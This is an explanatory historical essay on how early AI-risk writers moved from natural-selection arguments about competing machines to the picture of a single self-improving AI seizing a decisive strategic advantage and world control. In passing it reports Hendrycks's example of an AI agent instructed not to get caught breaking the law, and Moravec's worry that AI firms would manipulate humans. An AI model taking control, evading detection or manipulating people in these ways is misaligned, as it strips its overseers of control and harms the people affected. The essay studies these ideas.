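# How the single-superintelligence picture displaced natural-selection arguments in early AI risk writing

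## What do selection arguments, singletons and fast takeoff mean?

Writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence have worked with two broad pictures of what happens once machines can think at least as well as humans. In one, many such machines compete for customers, resources and room to grow, and the kinds that leave the most copies and successors come to make up the population, whether or not anyone wanted them. In the other, a single AI improves itself so fast that nothing else can catch up, takes control of the world, and keeps pursuing its original goals. Many futurists before 2000 expected something like the first. During the 2000s, a small group of writers, most of them connected with the Singularity Institute (a research non-profit) and the blog Overcoming Bias, came to reason mainly in terms of the second.

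What someone worried about AI should study depends on which picture they accept. If competition among many machines determines which values last, any one designer's intentions matter little, and it is more useful to study markets, arms races and rates of copying. If a single machine takes control, nearly everything depends on its goals, so the useful question is how to specify them correctly before it starts.

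### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection is Charles Darwin's and Alfred Wallace's explanation of how living things come to fit their surroundings without a designer. Wolves differ in the length of their legs. Longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and raise more cubs, and the cubs tend to have long legs too, so long legs spread. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's reasoning to three principles, which most later writers repeat in some form:

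- **Variation.** The individuals in a population differ from one another.
- **Inheritance.** Offspring tend to resemble their parents in the respects that matter for reproduction.
- **Differences in reproduction linked to the variation.** Some kinds leave more descendants than others, and they do so because of how they differ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats selection as a causal process, in which the variation has to affect the ability to survive and reproduce. If a flood happens to drown most of the short-legged wolves, leg length in the population changes, but this isn't selection, because leg length didn't affect which wolves survived.

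Lewontin's list doesn't mention DNA. Inheritance can run through genes, other parts of the cell or culture, as long as parents and offspring resemble each other. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Lewontin also described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules outside cells. A mutant RNA doubled about twice as fast as the ordinary kind when the mixture contained a chemical that hinders copying, but at the same speed without it. The surroundings therefore determine which variant does well, and whoever controls them has a good deal of control over the result.

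Philosophers have found counterexamples to the three principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes populations that meet them but don't change, for instance because each type spreads only while it is rare. It also reports an objection from the philosopher Samir Okasha that parents with a trait may have many offspring on average, and offspring may resemble their parents on average, but the parents with the most offspring may be the ones whose offspring don't resemble them. Price's equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations, accounts for this. Similarly, an AI model that thousands of companies adopt and then retrain beyond recognition has many descendants but passes on few of its traits.

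The conditions for natural selection can also hold for things people build. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of web browsers. Browsers differed in speed and features, users downloaded some more than others, and rivals copied what worked, until Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in favour of a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Engineers planned every one of those changes, but a designed variant can spread or die out just as a mutation can. Firms differ in how they hire, invest and check for danger, and profitable firms expand and are imitated, but they fit the conditions more loosely because a new manager may discard the habits that made the firm grow. The closest match to an organism would be a robot that can mine, manufacture and assemble more robots, each running the same program as the robot that built it, because the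 robot's own traits would then affect how many it builds.

A system can meet some of the conditions for natural selection without meeting the others. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a small language model that copies itself from a "genome" of code written by a larger one. It showed variation and inheritance, but the researchers had not observed selection, because the first version already copied itself so well that it had little room to improve. To look for selection, they had to build a deliberately bad copier and let it evolve in a population.

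### The form of a selection argument

A selection argument takes these conditions and draws a prediction about which traits or values will last. Spelled out, it needs more than Lewontin's three principles:

1. There will be a population of agents that differ in some trait.
2. An agent's copies, successors and imitators will tend to share the trait.
3. In the circumstances that actually hold, agents with the trait will leave more copies, successors or imitators because they have it.
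4. Nobody will be both able and willing to stop or redirect this process across the whole population.
5. The process will run for enough rounds to matter.
6. Therefore the trait will become common, whatever the agents or their makers intended.

The argument's form doesn't specify which trait spreads, so the same reasoning can support an optimistic or a pessimistic forecast. Hendrycks chooses selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends to be selfish. He imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. The example is persuasive only where detection is poor or fines are small, since companies are unlikely to copy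 an AI that gets its owner prosecuted. Hendrycks also allows that plain usefulness helps a product spread. Whether selfish agents win therefore depends on their surroundings, not on the three conditions alone.

Most of the dispute is over the premise that nobody controls the process. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose which systems reproduce and by what standard, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Dogs and wheat evolved under breeders, mostly in directions that suited the breeders. In a commentary, Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but argues that the paper overstates how near it is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that breeding can go wrong too, because a breeder judges a complex system by its behaviour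 and can easily miss a rare, catastrophic failure. Human control over selection comes in degrees, which is presumably why *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) asks for measurable thresholds before regulators rely on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios.

### The rival picture

The single-AI picture is a chain, and each link has its own vocabulary.

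The single-superintelligence picture begins with a *seed AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an initial AI designed to improve itself. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described the proposal as writing a moderately intelligent program that can modify its own code, then letting it make itself smarter and smarter. This process is called *recursive self-improvement* because each gain in ability also makes the AI better at finding the next one. If the gains come quickly, the result is a *fast takeoff*, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability within hours to months, too quickly for anyone else to respond. The AI then has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead over its rivals large enough to let it take complete control of the world, and it does so. It also has *goal stability*, so its final goals stay the same through all its later redesigns.

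The world at the end of this chain is one kind of *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word for any world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would also qualify, as would a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself because its followers favoured one another. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. A singleton can contain many different people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does.

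So a singleton need not be a single mind or result from a fast takeoff; nations could assemble one over centuries. A *unipolar* future has one dominant power, and a *multipolar* future has several, none of which can overrule the others. Both terms describe only the outcome, not how it came about.

### What each link does to selection

Self-improvement alone doesn't remove any of the conditions for natural selection. A thousand self-improving AIs would still differ, pass most of their traits to their next versions, and grow at different rates. Hendrycks expects self-improvement to pack many generations of AIs into a short time, which would speed up evolution. Self-improvement does change the source of new variants, because an AI that understands its own design can pick changes it expects to help instead of relying on lucky errors.

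A fast takeoff leaves time for few rounds of selection. A single round of unequal copying shifts the mix of types a little, and large effects usually take many rounds. If the whole takeoff lasts a week, companies and governments have time to copy, imitate and replace one another's systems only a few times. The AI may rewrite itself thousands of times in that week, but those rewrites are one agent's decisions, not selection among rivals.

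Once the leading AI is too far ahead to catch, differences among the remaining AIs no longer affect who runs the world. The chain of argument therefore rules out selection among rivals after one AI has won, but not before. A race with one winner is itself an extreme case of unequal success, and if reckless developers finish sooner than careful ones, competition has already helped determine what sort of AI takes over.

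A ruling AI could break the link between its subjects' traits and how much they reproduce. Even if its subjects varied and passed on their traits, it could ensure that the aggressive ones had no more offspring than the rest. Bostrom described this as "deliberately reshaping the fitness function", and the LessWrong wiki's *Singleton* likewise gives holding Darwinian pressures in check as an example of what a suitable singleton could do.

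An AI running a planet would presumably run many copies of itself and keep building successors. If their goals came to differ, all three conditions for selection could return inside the singleton, and the copies most inclined to make more copies would become more common. Goal stability removes this last source of variation. Copies could still differ in speed or skill, but the same goals would be in charge whichever copy won a contest. Without goal stability, the singleton is open to *value drift*, a gradual change in the values of an agent or in the mix of values across a population.

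The links depend on each other. If improvement is slow, several AIs develop side by side and the future is more likely to be multipolar. If the leader's advantage is large but not decisive, it has to bargain, and its rivals keep reproducing. A singleton formed by treaty could restrain selection without any of the earlier links, which is one reason to keep the concept separate from the AI story that made it famous.

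### The people and where they wrote

Much of this argument took place on mailing lists and blogs. The Extropians were a group of technological optimists centred in California. Their magazine, co-edited by the philosopher Max More, first appeared in 1988, and their email list followed in 1991. Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several of them, reported that the great majority were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government. People with those politics may well have found it natural to imagine a future of open competition, but this is a guess about their motives and doesn't show whether their arguments were sound.

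Yudkowsky came out of this circle. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list "the original parent" of his own new list and passed on a complaint that the older one spent too little time on what to do now. According to Goertzel, discussions on the new list led to the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the founding to July 2000 and the first email on another list, SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), to 6 February 2000. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky wrote that SL4's members usually preferred advanced topics to rehashing the basics. He signed that message as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute and thanked the Extropy Institute for the use of its chat server, so the two circles were still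 on good terms.

The singleton idea was in print some four years before the blog Overcoming Bias existed, so it cannot have begun there or on the later blog LessWrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published remarks on it in 2002 and wrote them up at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in a note dated 2005, which a journal printed in 2006. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and an early list of contributors included both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated self-improving AI there at length in November and December 2008. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong as a community blog, using his Overcoming Bias posts as its first material.

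### "Displaced" as a historical claim

The later sections test the historical claim that the single-AI picture displaced selection arguments. The claim could be true in a strong sense, if writers gave reasons against selection arguments and won, or in a weaker sense, if they simply turned to other questions. It could also be largely false. Bostrom's note counts against the simplest version, because it gives avoiding "undesirable evolutionary pathways" as one reason to want a singleton, which shows that he was still thinking about selection. In the claim's favor, Müller and colleagues still called the possibility of evolving AI "underappreciated" in safety debates in 2026. This is weak evidence, since authors presenting a risk tend to say that others have neglected it, but it is what we would expect if the subject had dropped out of view.

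The surviving record is also uneven. In a 1999 exchange, *Re: Nextropians*, another subscriber told Yudkowsky that the Extropians list had once been open only to paying members and that nobody had archived its early days. A comment on *An interactive version of the Extropians mailing list* describes a later gap of about a year and a half between two public archives. Counting posts therefore cannot show how common selection arguments were on the list in the early 1990s, so we have to rely more on the books and essays of the period.

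## How did futurists before 2000 expect machines to evolve?

Two of the fullest pre-2000 accounts of competing machines came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Robin Hanson, the economist who later started Overcoming Bias. Moravec described robot companies that leave Earth and compete for room in space. Hanson modeled the economies of copied human minds and of interstellar colonists, and tried to derive which values would spread in each. Both had to explain why selection should still matter among minds that can plan ahead and redesign themselves.

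### Moravec's robots

According to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) plots the history of computing power on a curve and compares it with an estimate of the power of biological brains. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec estimated that a computer needs a billion calculations per second to match a human retina and ten trillion to match a whole brain. Machine calculation had been getting a thousand times faster every twenty years, so he expected robots with roughly reptilian brainpower in 2000–2010 and human-level robots in 2030–2040.

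He thought of these machines as humanity's offspring, as the book's title suggests. Roboticists would add abilities a few at a time, much as evolution had added them to animals. Some people would join the machines by replacing their own bodies and brains part by part. He wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or turned itself into something new, depending on one's point of view.

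In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) described how the successors would compete. Robots spread through space until little undeveloped territory is left, then compete by making better use of the matter they already hold. Eventually most of the inhabited universe becomes one computer network, where programs sell their work for memory and computing time. Programs that earn too little shrink, disappear or merge with others, while successful ones grow. Moravec thought the closest existing parallel was the rise and fall of corporations.

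The parallel with corporations leaves it unclear what gets inherited, because a program that grows isn't leaving offspring, and one that can rewrite itself needn't resemble what it was last year. Moravec addressed this in his 1993 essay, where he coined the name "Exes" for the inhabitants of space, who are former humans and divisions of robot companies whose parent firms have failed. Exes propagate mostly by rebuilding themselves, and they can make changes that no animal species can, such as switching to an iron skeleton. "Even so," Moravec wrote, "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter."

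His reason was that foresight is limited. An Ex lives among other Exes at least as complicated as itself, so it can't predict them well, and building a prototype reveals only the problems that show up quickly. Some redesigns will therefore be serious mistakes. Exes that make big mistakes, or too many small ones, perish, and the lucky few that make mostly good choices become the founders of the next generations.

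Exes also have reason to keep old rules that have worked, because they can't foresee the long-run effects of basic traits like generosity or aggression. Moravec suggested that each Ex would divide its mind into a detailed design that it often revises and a "constitution" of general principles that it almost never changes. Occasionally an Ex alters its constitution slightly or borrows part of another's. Exes with better constitutions become more common, so the constitutions evolve. In his scheme, constitutions serve as the Exes' DNA, providing the missing means of inheritance.

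The point about foresight is good, and greater intelligence doesn't remove it, because the rivals become more intelligent too. But it holds only if there are many rivals of comparable strength. Moravec mentioned that large Exes would absorb small ones and sometimes split up or found colonies. He gave no reason to expect the splitting to keep pace with the absorbing, so the essay doesn't rule out one Ex absorbing all the others.

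Moravec expected the winners to cooperate as well as compete. An Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably lose its matter, energy and useful ideas to them. But Exes would live a very long time and could remember their dealings with billions of others, so cheats would struggle to find partners. He expected most conflicts to end in compromises or mergers, and former humans to stay "humanly decent".

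### What Moravec expected for humans

Moravec expected humans on Earth to enter a long retirement. Robot industries would do all the useful work, and governments would tax them to fund a pension, with voters lowering the retirement age "towards birth" until the pension supported nearly everyone. Robots would never get the vote. The law would also require each robot company's motives to include something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, a duty to suppress outlaw companies, and anti-trust rules to break up any company that grew too large.

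Moravec expected that robot companies on Earth would still evolve, but under human control, since only those that pleased human customers could pay their taxes. This is a "breeder" scenario in Müller and colleagues' later terms. Moravec thought it could go wrong if companies competing for customers built ever better models of human psychology and ended up steering people "like adults redirecting toddlers".

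Anyone who wanted to go beyond broad biological limits would have to give up their legal standing as a human, their pension and their right to live on Earth. In return, they would receive enough money to set up in space. Moravec warned that those who waited too long might find established Exes ready to absorb them when they arrived.

*Pigs in Cyberspace* is bleaker about uploaded humans. Moravec argued that a human mind goes mad without a body and senses, so a human in the network has to pay for a simulated body and for translating everything it deals with into things it can see and touch. He compared such a human to a person in a deep-diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. To save money, the human replaces the simulated body, then the senses, then the inner workings of thought, with programs bought from AIs. No one forces these changes, but the mind that results "could in no sense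 be considered any longer human".

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer whose essays had popularized the idea of a technological "singularity", summed up Moravec's scenario in 1998: old-style humans get the Earth, and there is "hardball competition" everywhere else. He hoped Moravec's next book, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, would describe it.

This division seems unlikely to last. The robots on Earth obey because of laws built into them, but by Moravec's account those laws matter less and less to companies in space, which alter themselves without oversight from human voters. Earth would then be near much more powerful companies that had no obligations to it. Moravec saw this danger and suggested that the law-abiding companies might defend the planet, but those companies would be tame and heavily taxed, and he expected the ones in space to develop faster.

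### Hanson's copied workers

Hanson (1994) based his first model, in *If Uploads Come First*, on the possibility that AI is very hard to design. He imagined that scientists learn to model small parts of the brain, such as single cells, before anyone can write an intelligent program from scratch. They could then take a brain apart, record each piece and its connections, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. The result is an *upload* (later writers often call it an *emulation*), software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Its makers needn't understand how it thinks, just as a programmer can move software to a new kind of computer without understanding what the software does.

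Hanson's main example was an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She doesn't care whether there are more of her, but she will agree to a copy if the copy would find its life worth living. An investor offers to lend the copy the money for its brain and body. To use invented numbers, suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, the copy can live acceptably on $20,000, and its loan costs $10,000 a year. Another copy is worth making at any wage above $30,000. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down a little, so copying continues until the wage is close to $30,000.

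The other lawyers don't have to agree to this. It takes only a few willing uploads, as long as there are enough of them that they can't conspire to keep wages up. Lawyers who need more than $30,000 lose their jobs, even though the total number of lawyers rises, and many of those working are copies of one person. The same thing happens in trades where no upload has any training, because an investor can lend a copy the money to learn the trade.

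Hanson thought the population explosion might stop when hardly any capable upload thought another copy worth making at the going wage, or might continue until wages fell to subsistence, the level below which a worker would produce too little to support itself. Few productive people today would accept a subsistence wage, so with today's values the explosion would stop early. But Hanson argued that values would change, because uploads willing to work for less would multiply. Soon most uploads would share the values of the few most extreme people among the first to be copied.

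This first stage is *sorting*, in which the proportions of existing types change because some spread faster than others. It requires no mutation and no new kind of mind. Further change would depend on how far an upload's values drift with age or adjust to hardship. Hanson expected investors to speed up the process by seeking out people with extreme and pliable values, who were the most likely to repay their loans.

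Hanson expected uploads who were shy about copying themselves to lose ground. Those who copied wildly, because they liked having many copies, would become numerous at first and then fall behind too. In the long run, selection would favour lineages that earned the highest return on everything they spent, whether on copies, skills or rest, since wealth buys more copies. So uploads wouldn't become as poor as possible, but they would give up any "frills" that didn't make them more productive.

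Attitudes to death would also change. An upload might have the chance to create a copy that would probably run out of money and lose its hardware, but had a small chance of earning a fortune. Most people would refuse, but an upload who thought losing the copy was little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much would accept. Over many such gambles, its lineage would gain more than it lost.

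Hanson also explained why we don't already live in such a world. He accepted that selection should eventually favour people who want large families, and gave the example of the Hutterites, a US religious group that had averaged nine children per family for a century. But human generations are long, so technology and the economy change faster than selection can change people's values. A copy of an upload, by contrast, is a trained adult from the start, and its values match the original's far more closely than a child's match a parent's. The upload population could grow as fast as factories could build hardware.

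The argument about wages is strong if uploads are cheap, human-like labour is still worth buying, and the law allows copying. The last condition is the most doubtful. Hanson replied that without a world government some country would allow uploads, and that even under a world government people might copy in secret. This shows that a ban would not stop all copying, but wages would collapse only if there were enough copies to fill whole trades. A government that couldn't find every hidden copy might still keep them too few to set wages.

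### Hanson's colonists

Hanson's second model came out of the search for alien civilisations. Some astronomers had already used selection arguments to make comforting predictions about aliens. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) quoted Michael Papagiannis, who had argued that only civilisations that replace material growth with non-material goals survive, so natural selection would fill the galaxy with "highly ethical and spiritual" ones. Carl Sagan and William Newman had argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves before they can spread. Hanson thought these arguments rested on astronomers' intuitions about societies, and he wanted a model to show which assumptions led to which conclusions.

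The model has "oases", such as stars, separated by nearly empty space. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, and the colony later launches seeds of its own. Hanson made four assumptions that matter for selection:

- Colonists differ in their values, or their values can mutate.
- Each colony is free to act on its own values.
- Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it.
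- The wave of colonists travels far enough, before meeting a wave from elsewhere, for selection to determine who is at the front.

A colony chooses how long to grow before launching, how far its seeds fly, how fast they go and how tough they are. Let R be the resources it has when it launches, after fixed costs. Let C be the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. The expected number of surviving seeds is then

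G = R / (C × A)

Waiting longer raises R but delays the next generation. If each generation advances a distance x in a time T, which includes both growth and flight, the lineage averages a speed of x/T. Hanson's central result is that the colonists at the front will be those with the highest x/T possible with G at 1 or more.

An invented example shows how impatient colonists could reach every new oasis first. Suppose seeds fly ten light years in twenty years, one in a thousand survives, and a colony's resources double every ten years. A patient colony grows for sixty years and launches 4,000 seeds, of which four survive. Its lineage quadruples every eighty years and advances at an eighth of the speed of light. An impatient colony grows for forty years and launches 1,000 seeds, of which one survives. Its lineage at the front stays the same size but advances at a sixth of the speed of light.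 After 1,200 years the impatient lineage is 200 light years out and the patient one 150. A colony that waited thirty years would launch 500 seeds, too few on average to replace itself, so its lineage would die out.

At the front, then, the enormous growth at each oasis only replaces the seeds that die between oases, so toughness becomes very valuable. If seeds face the same risk over every mile, making them twice as tough raises their odds of survival from one in a trillion to one in a million. Hanson concluded that a trillion plain seeds are worth only as much as a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

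Some seeds land late or in the wrong place and fall behind. Hanson assumed that their descendants keep the values of those at the front, so they hurry after it instead of settling down. He compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. A region could look quiet and unused long after the wave had passed, which he offered as one possible reason we see no aliens. The model also predicts a visible wall of activity at some distance, with used-up oases and dead seeds nearby, but nobody had found any of these.

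Colonists in Hanson's model choose only between growing at home and launching seeds, and they value a landing only for the later landings it leads to. The model leaves out enjoyment, though people often describe it as a choice between enjoying resources and spending them on expansion. Hanson assumed that selection had already removed every other value at the front, so the model can't be used to estimate how much colonists who also wanted pleasant lives would lose. A 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium raised the question of how large an advantage a civilisation that cares only about spreading would have over a neighbour that fills its star systems with happy people. If the advantage is small, a good deal of the universe could still go to the neighbour.

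Hanson had announced the paper on the Extropians list in March 1998, and subscribers soon found other weak points. The programmer Wei Dai suggested that colonists might enforce property rights. Hanson answered that anyone who got ahead of the wave would be very hard to catch, because the resources needed to catch them rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai then asked whether the pressure for speed would act only at the borders between regions and not in the interiors. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long but said someone would have to model it. Another subscriber objected that mutation would produce "squatters" who stay behind and use what the pioneers left. Hanson found this plausible but admitted he hadn't modelled it. He added that it wasn't clear how much such entities would mutate, a question the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had already raised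 about artificial replicators.

The outcome also depends on the number of generations. Hanson's colonists hop between fairly close oases, so selection acts repeatedly. The later paper *Space races* contrasts this with a plan to fly very long distances in a few generations, where competition might lead to different strategies. If one authority controlled all the colonists from the start, it could forbid the race. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate, and Bostrom proposed a singleton partly to prevent this kind of evolution.

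### Welcoming it, predicting it and fearing it

Moravec mostly welcomed machine evolution. The magazine writer Charles Platt, who interviewed him, reported that Moravec expected robots to become as smart as humans by 2040 and then displace us. This didn't worry him, partly because he expected the robots to love us. In *Superhumanism*, Platt also quotes him asking whether we really want thousands more years of "the same old human soap opera". In a harsher 1993 exchange with the writer Mark Dery, quoted by Goertzel, Moravec dismissed the effects of robots on society as largely irrelevant because humans would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel thought he was playing devil's advocate. That is probably at least partly right, since Moravec published a detailed plan that same year for giving everyone a pension. But the remark and the plan are consistent if he wanted humans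 to be comfortable and also thought their comfort wouldn't matter much in the long run.

Many Extropians had political reasons to trust competition. Their published principles, as Goertzel quotes them, favoured decentralised power and preferred "bargaining over battling, and exchange over compulsion". Some Extropians expected machines to extend what free-market thinkers call *spontaneous order*, meaning arrangements that grow out of many people's separate choices without anyone planning them. Alexander Chislenko, an Extropian who designed recommendation software, imagined a "hypereconomy" in which AI agents pay one another small sums for everything, including advice about where to get advice. Rewards would go to whatever others found useful, without government direction.

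This trust in markets makes most sense while humans are the customers. On Moravec's Earth, humans hold the money and the votes, so competing robots have to please them. Hanson's uploads increasingly sell to one another, and Moravec's Exes don't need human customers. In both cases, a market can work well and still do nothing for ordinary people. Moravec, whom Goertzel called an Extropian hero, evidently didn't rely on the market alone, because his plan for Earth needs heavy taxes, mandatory rules inside every company and a police force.

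Hanson is harder to classify. He found the upload scenario exciting and recommended accepting it, but his reasons concerned total wealth and the risks of delay. He expected ordinary people's wages to fall while the economy grew, so those who owned shares in firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. People with only their labour to sell would lose, and he suggested paying them from a tax on uploads. He thought delay would make the change more sudden and therefore more dangerous. He argued that the poor copies had chosen to be many and poor rather than one and rich, as parents do when they spend their money on children. That argument is less convincing when selection has favoured the people who would make that choice. In the colonisation paper he made no recommendation and described the result as a fire.

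Vinge was both frightened and hopeful about superhuman machines. He thought their arrival might destroy humanity, but in an essay for a 1996 science-fiction convention he argued that people fear evolution because they picture animals killing each other. Bacteria, however, swap genes across very different types, so the losers' solutions often survive in the winners. Similarly, when a company fails, its staff usually take their knowledge elsewhere. Vinge expected machine minds to have similarly loose boundaries, so that their competition would be "more a sharing in which the losers continue to participate". This would preserve selection among ideas and avoid most of the deaths, but it would also undermine the notion of a lasting self.

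### The 1998 symposium

In 1998 Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's idea of the singularity. Vinge reduced the idea to two claims, that superhuman intelligence may be only some years away and that progress after it would be harder for us to understand than past progress. Hanson reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did, including Max More, Bostrom, Chislenko and Yudkowsky. Vinge replied to them all, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

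Futurists before 2000 disagreed about nearly everything that separates the single-superintelligence picture from the natural-selection one. Vinge expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. Max More doubted that superhuman AI would follow quickly from human-level AI, or that everything would then change within weeks. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that superhuman machines might never dominate us, just as humans have never dominated bacteria. In his replies, Vinge treated Moravec's competing robots as another possibility, one that would go with a slow transition. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, quoted him telling the list that the form of the world after superhuman intelligence was "not at all specified or restricted".

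In this debate, Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, argued that we might still draw some simple conclusions about superhuman minds, even if they are as far above us as we are above ants and predicting their behaviour seems hopeless. Finney (1998) suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection could be an example, since we can use it to predict which behaviour lasts without knowing what the minds are thinking.

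Hanson was disappointed that many people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so no single view received enough criticism to make progress. He also told Yudkowsky, who had offered an analysis in support of Vinge, that its assumptions were too unusual to represent Vinge's view. Hanson had picked the guests and most of them declined, so the symposium can't show how common each opinion was, but in late 1998 people in this small circle were arguing about fast and slow transitions, and about competition and domination, without treating any of them as the default.

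One of Vinge's replies comes close to the single-superintelligence picture that later became dominant. He imagined two nations with military programmes to build a superhuman mind, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently. They spy on each other, speed up their work, and take very large risks in the last hours. Vinge thought this might be "a real extinction event".

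## Why was the singleton proposed?

Vinge's race between two nations had a precedent on the Extropians list, where Nick Bostrom had argued in August 1997, a year before the symposium, that one power would probably end up ruling the world. By 2004 he was arguing that a single world authority might be the only way to keep evolution from destroying what people value. His term "singleton" came to refer to both the power he had predicted and the authority he later saw as a possible remedy.

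### The first power with nanotechnology

Bostrom's forecast was about nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things atom by atom with tiny machines, some of which could copy themselves. Another subscriber had assumed that the first power to develop it wouldn't gain world dominion, which Bostrom called "very dubious". Mark Grant replied with two imaginary posts making the same prediction, one dated 1937 about nuclear weapons and one dated 1337 about gunpowder. Bostrom answered that this time one group might already be strong enough to stop everyone else's research, and that the winner of a nanotechnology war could easily repair the damage.

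Carl Feynman, another subscriber, expected progress to be too gradual for a takeover. The first machines would be made of soft materials, each generation would build a slightly stiffer one, and each step would take thousands of person-years of expert work. Rivals would have fought with the weaker machines for years before anyone had the strongest. Bostrom replied that each step would help the leader reach the next, and that a superintelligence could do the design work very quickly. He thought that even on a slow path, some small step would bring a huge military advantage.

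Feynman also doubted that conquest would be profitable, because nanotechnology would make everything cheaper, not just war, and a country short of raw materials could get them from the asteroid belt. Bostrom thought the victor would gain "half the universe" and remove an enemy that might attack later. He expected rival powers to merge by negotiation, or the stronger to destroy or disarm the weaker. His answer is a good one for a power that wants as much of the universe as it can get, but less convincing for a government with ordinary ambitions. Bostrom conceded that democratic control would complicate matters and that nuclear weapons might deter attacks early on.

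In *Goo prophylaxis*, posted in September, Bostrom (1997) listed four points on which he thought the subscribers nearly agreed. One was that any defence against runaway self-copying machines would have to be global. Another was that a nanotechnology power without moral scruples would gain more than it lost by eliminating its competitors, if it could. Grant had accused him of siding with the Borg, the *Star Trek* collective that absorbs everyone it meets. Bostrom said he had taken no side and was discussing what was likely, "not, what would be nicest if it happened". His reasons were military and technical, and the posts contain no argument about which values selection would favour.

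### From forecast to choice

Selection first came up in November 1998, when Bostrom tried to explain to the list what he meant by a singleton, though he admitted he still had no good definition. He wrote that it had more to do with "global efficiency" and didn't have to be one mind. Hanson's colonisation race was incompatible with a singleton because the race would waste resources on a global scale. Bostrom left open what goal the efficiency would serve, but one possibility was to let humans and their successors pursue their own aims without coercion.

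McCluskey (1998), another subscriber, thought this sounded like a "noncoercive world government", and that the oddness of the phrase probably showed how hard it would be to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires at once. Bostrom replied that a singleton could, for example, arrange the world of uploads so that they had no physical means of hurting each other, stealing, or forcibly keeping others out of communities they wanted to join. The rules would be part of the environment, so the singleton wouldn't need to police each person.

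Bostrom ended the November post by asking why anyone should think about what happens after the singularity. He reported that Yudkowsky expected the period afterward to take care of itself. Bostrom thought that several paths might be open and that human choices before the singularity might determine which one the world followed. On this view, people could try to bring about or avoid a singleton.

### Two ways for evolution to go wrong

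*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), circulated in draft in May 2001, gave the full argument for a singleton as a remedy. Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced minds and civilisation and so will probably keep improving things. He replied that past progress may have been luck, and that even if it wasn't, the trend could change. He listed self-improving AI with badly chosen goals among the sudden catastrophes, which he set aside to examine what could go wrong slowly, while life kept getting more complex.

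His first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, begins with uploads that copy themselves freely. Engineers learn to split minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload can then rent an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic. Later it rents a language module, and eventually an "executive-module" that reads its goals and manages its life. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves lose out to those who rent. Eventually, the economy may have no place for anything like a human mind.

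Bostrom feared that if machines replaced biological humans, none of the machines would be conscious. He did not object to the replacement itself. People generally value a corporation only for what it does for the people in it, and he thought the same would be true of an assembly of unconscious modules. A society made only of such assemblies could be rich and ingenious, but nobody would be there to benefit. He admitted that this future might never arise, because the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind. That could happen if, for example, an arithmetic module worked well only with a language module built to match it, and both had to match the executive module. He saw no good reason to count on this.

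In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, consciousness survives but most of what makes it worthwhile disappears. People enjoy jokes, music, sport and friendship because the tendencies behind them helped their ancestors reproduce. In the future, the fittest workers may be those who do nothing but repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom shared Hanson's view that present comfort depends on slow human reproduction. To illustrate how far human desires lag behind modern conditions, he pointed out that a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, but hardly anyone does. He added that even colonising space at the speed of light wouldn't provide enough resources for uploads to copy themselves without limit. If uploads doubled their numbers only once a year, their population would grow about a thousandfold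 between the tenth and twentieth years of expansion, while their territory would grow eightfold.

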